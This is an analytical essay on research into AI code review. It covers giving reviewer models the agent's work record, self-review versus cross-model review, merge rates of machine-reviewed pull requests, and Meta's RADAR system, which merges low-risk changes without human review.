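In one of their tasks, an agent had to give cattrs, a Python library, a new way of converting data. The agent wrote in its record that the new code would still use any conversion functions that developers had registered. To check this, the reviewer registered a function that always returned 999. The new code returned 1, so it was ignoring the registered function. The reviewer might have thought to check this from the diff alone, but with the record, the reviewer knew exactly which assumption to test.

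The study covers 339 patches by three coding models on the 113 DeepSWE tasks, all reviewed by GPT-5.6 Sol. To decide what there was to find, the researchers had the same model compare each patch with the reference patch and write comments on its problems, 882 in total. They then counted how many of these the reviewer also raised:

| What the reviewer had besides the code | All problems found | Problems that made the task fail | Typical cost per review |
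|---|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 23.0% | 22.9% | $0.36 to $0.56 |
| Diff and the agent's messages | 29.0% | 30.8% | $0.45 to $0.60 |
| Diff and a list of questions drawn from the record | 30.4% | 40.4% | $1.13 to $2.06 |

In the last row, the reviewer first turned the record into questions, each tied to an event in the record, a place in the code and a check to run. Giving the reviewer the whole record without this step raised the share of problems found to only 25.9%, and the reviewer opened only about a tenth of the text.

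The comparison favours the record because the diff-only reviewer didn't get the original request, which is part of the record. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowing what the user wanted. A fairer baseline would have included the request, since most pull requests at least summarise it.

Luo and colleagues also didn't measure false alarms, but the better results don't seem to come just from writing more comments. On GPT-5.5's code in one review tool, the list of questions increased the number of comments from 376 to 394 and the number of known problems found from 99 to 129. The best method still missed about 70% of the problems on the researchers' list, some of which may be differences in design rather than mistakes.

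All of these reviewers were machines. A person might find the record just as useful, but reading it could use up the time it saved. The agent's messages are probably the most practical part to show people, since they are shorter and contain the claims worth checking.

### Using the same model to write and review

A model that reviews its own code may overlook mistakes for the same reason it made them. In the study by Luo and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, when given only the diff, found 16% to 17% of the listed problems in its own code and 24% to 28% of those in other models' code. But its own code had far fewer listed problems (185, against 342 and 355 for the other two models), and those may have been harder to find.

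*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) made a more direct comparison using planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean, a third of them Python code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts, and then planted five errors in each. Claude later reviewed the work in fresh sessions, without access to the original conversation, and GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed it too. Two Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85.

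The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer, not because it was a different one. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 errors against 82 on the 145 errors where the comparison was possible. To see whether the models missed different errors, Song measured their overlap:

**overlap = errors that both reviews found ÷ errors that at least one found**

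The overlap averaged 52% between two Claude reviews, 46% between Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% between Claude and the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash. So different models find somewhat different errors. When Claude was paired with GPT-5.4, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, for a combined total of 85 different errors. The total would have been about 96 if their misses had been unrelated, so some errors seem to be hard for both.

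On the Python code alone, Claude did better than any other model on a score that counts both missed errors and false alarms. A blind spot would have led to the opposite result. But there were only ten pieces of code, and the scoring was crude. A program matched comments to errors by location and by Korean keywords. Many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct comments. This could also have exaggerated the mixed pair's advantage.

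*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of two stronger models on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the author's program but couldn't run the code. It returned the program either unchanged or corrected.

| Author | Reviewer | Solved before review | Solved after review | Programs fixed | Programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
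| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its 33 failures when it reviewed its own work. Claude and GPT-5.5 each repaired three of Claude's ten failures, so a different reviewer did no better there than the author. The two reviewers differed more in how often they broke working programs. GPT-5.5 replaced 13 of Claude's working programs with broken ones, in one case by swapping a sound method for a new one that failed. This is the most harmful kind of false alarm, and a reviewer that could only comment would have left the working program in place.

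These results suggest that ability matters more than independence when choosing a reviewer. A capable reviewer from another developer probably finds a few errors that the author's model would miss, but a weaker one can easily make things worse. Contest problems also state everything the program must do. But if a request is wrong or incomplete, as when nobody mentions that invoices have a time of day, two different models may well make the same wrong assumption.

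### Machine reviewers in open-source projects

Public projects merge pull requests less often when only machines have reviewed them than when only humans have. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,109 pull requests from the AIDev dataset. Among those that had received comments but no formal approval or request for changes, projects merged 45.2% of the 281 reviewed only by machines and 68.4% of the 1,176 reviewed only by humans.

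Maintainers choose where to spend their time, so the gap doesn't show that machine review makes a pull request less likely to be merged. Suppose there are 100 promising pull requests, of which projects merge 80%, and 100 unpromising ones, of which they merge 30%, whoever reviews them. If people comment on 75 of the promising ones and 25 of the others, and leave the rest to machines, the merge rate will be 67.5% with human review and 42.5% with machine review. That 25-point difference is roughly the size of the gap in the study, even though the choice of reviewer didn't affect whether any pull request in the example was merged.

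The researchers also attribute rejections to noisy comments. Judging mainly by keywords, they found that fewer than about a third of the comments raised a serious issue in 60.2% of the 98 machine-reviewed pull requests that projects closed without merging. But they didn't do the same count for merged pull requests. If the comments on those were just as noisy, noise wouldn't explain the rejections. Some of the machine reviewers were security scanners, which check only for a narrow range of problems.

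Following the same projects over time avoids some of these problems. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) tracked 207 projects and 1.02 million pull requests through three periods: before AI reviewers, after the first language-model reviewer, and after the first agent reviewer, which can explore the code and run tools. Between the first and third periods, the time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand changed lines in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 in those that moved quickly to agents. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on the earlier language-model reviewers.

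Part of this speedup could come from measuring time per thousand lines. If a 500-line change and a 1,000-line change both take two days, the first counts as four days per thousand lines and the second as two. In the projects that got faster, reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes.

The study found no matching improvement in review quality, but it measured quality indirectly. It counted warning signs in the review process, not bugs. These signs included a missing description and one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. The second sign accounted for most of the increase in warning signs. A machine that reviews every pull request will always trigger it, so the increase is weak evidence of harm.

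People's responses to the machine's review are more worrying. In most of the faster reviews, an agent posted a summary and a person answered with one short comment. One reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and merged the change. This suggests that the reviewer relied on the agent's account instead of checking the fix.

### Letting low-risk changes through at Meta

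Meta has gone further and removed human review from some changes altogether. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the company's system, RADAR, which is close to what Monperrus proposed for routine changes. It passes a change through several filters, and sends it to a person if any of them objects:

1. **Where the change comes from.** RADAR excludes open-source code, code under financial-reporting rules and other sensitive areas. Many of the remaining changes come from AI agents working from a stored prompt for a routine job, such as removing dead code. Each prompt needs a clean record over the previous 60 days, with no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people.
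2. **How risky it looks.** A separate model predicts how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in a live service. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes go on. The limit is the safest 20% for most AI-written changes and 50% for prompts with a good record.
3. **What it does.** A language model reads the change and has to place every part of it in a safe category, such as added tests or tidied imports, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug or security problem disqualifies the change.

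Simple rewrites that follow a fixed rule skip the last two filters, because people have already approved the rule. RADAR also limits how many changes can be submitted from each prompt in a day, and it waits before merging AI-written changes so that a person can object. Meta can pause any source that causes an incident.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, and it was handling up to 25,000 a day. Its changes had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the production incident rate of other changes. At that scale, these rates are good evidence that a company can safely skip human review for some changes.

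It is much weaker evidence that RADAR reviews as well as a person, because the system picks changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then account for only 40% of the incidents, so the flagged changes would have 13.5 times their incident rate before anyone had reviewed either group. RADAR's filters are stricter than the one in this example. A fair comparison would be with equally low-risk changes that people reviewed, which the paper doesn't provide.

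Meta also relaxed one of its risk limits from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. The approval rate reached 60.3%, and the paper reports no loss of safety. But it doesn't give the earlier approval rate, or separate incident rates for before and after, so it is hard to tell how much relaxing the limit affected approvals or safety.

The paper reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. This most likely means that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make RADAR's time about 77% lower. If it means 3.3 times as long, RADAR's time was about 70% lower. The paper doesn't give the actual times, which would settle the question. The time that changes spent waiting for review and under review fell by 35%. Neither figure comes from a randomized comparison, and simple changes would probably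 have closed sooner even without RADAR.

As at Google, the revert rate leaves out most minor errors, and so does the incident rate. RADAR could merge many outdated docstrings and duplicate helpers without affecting either rate.
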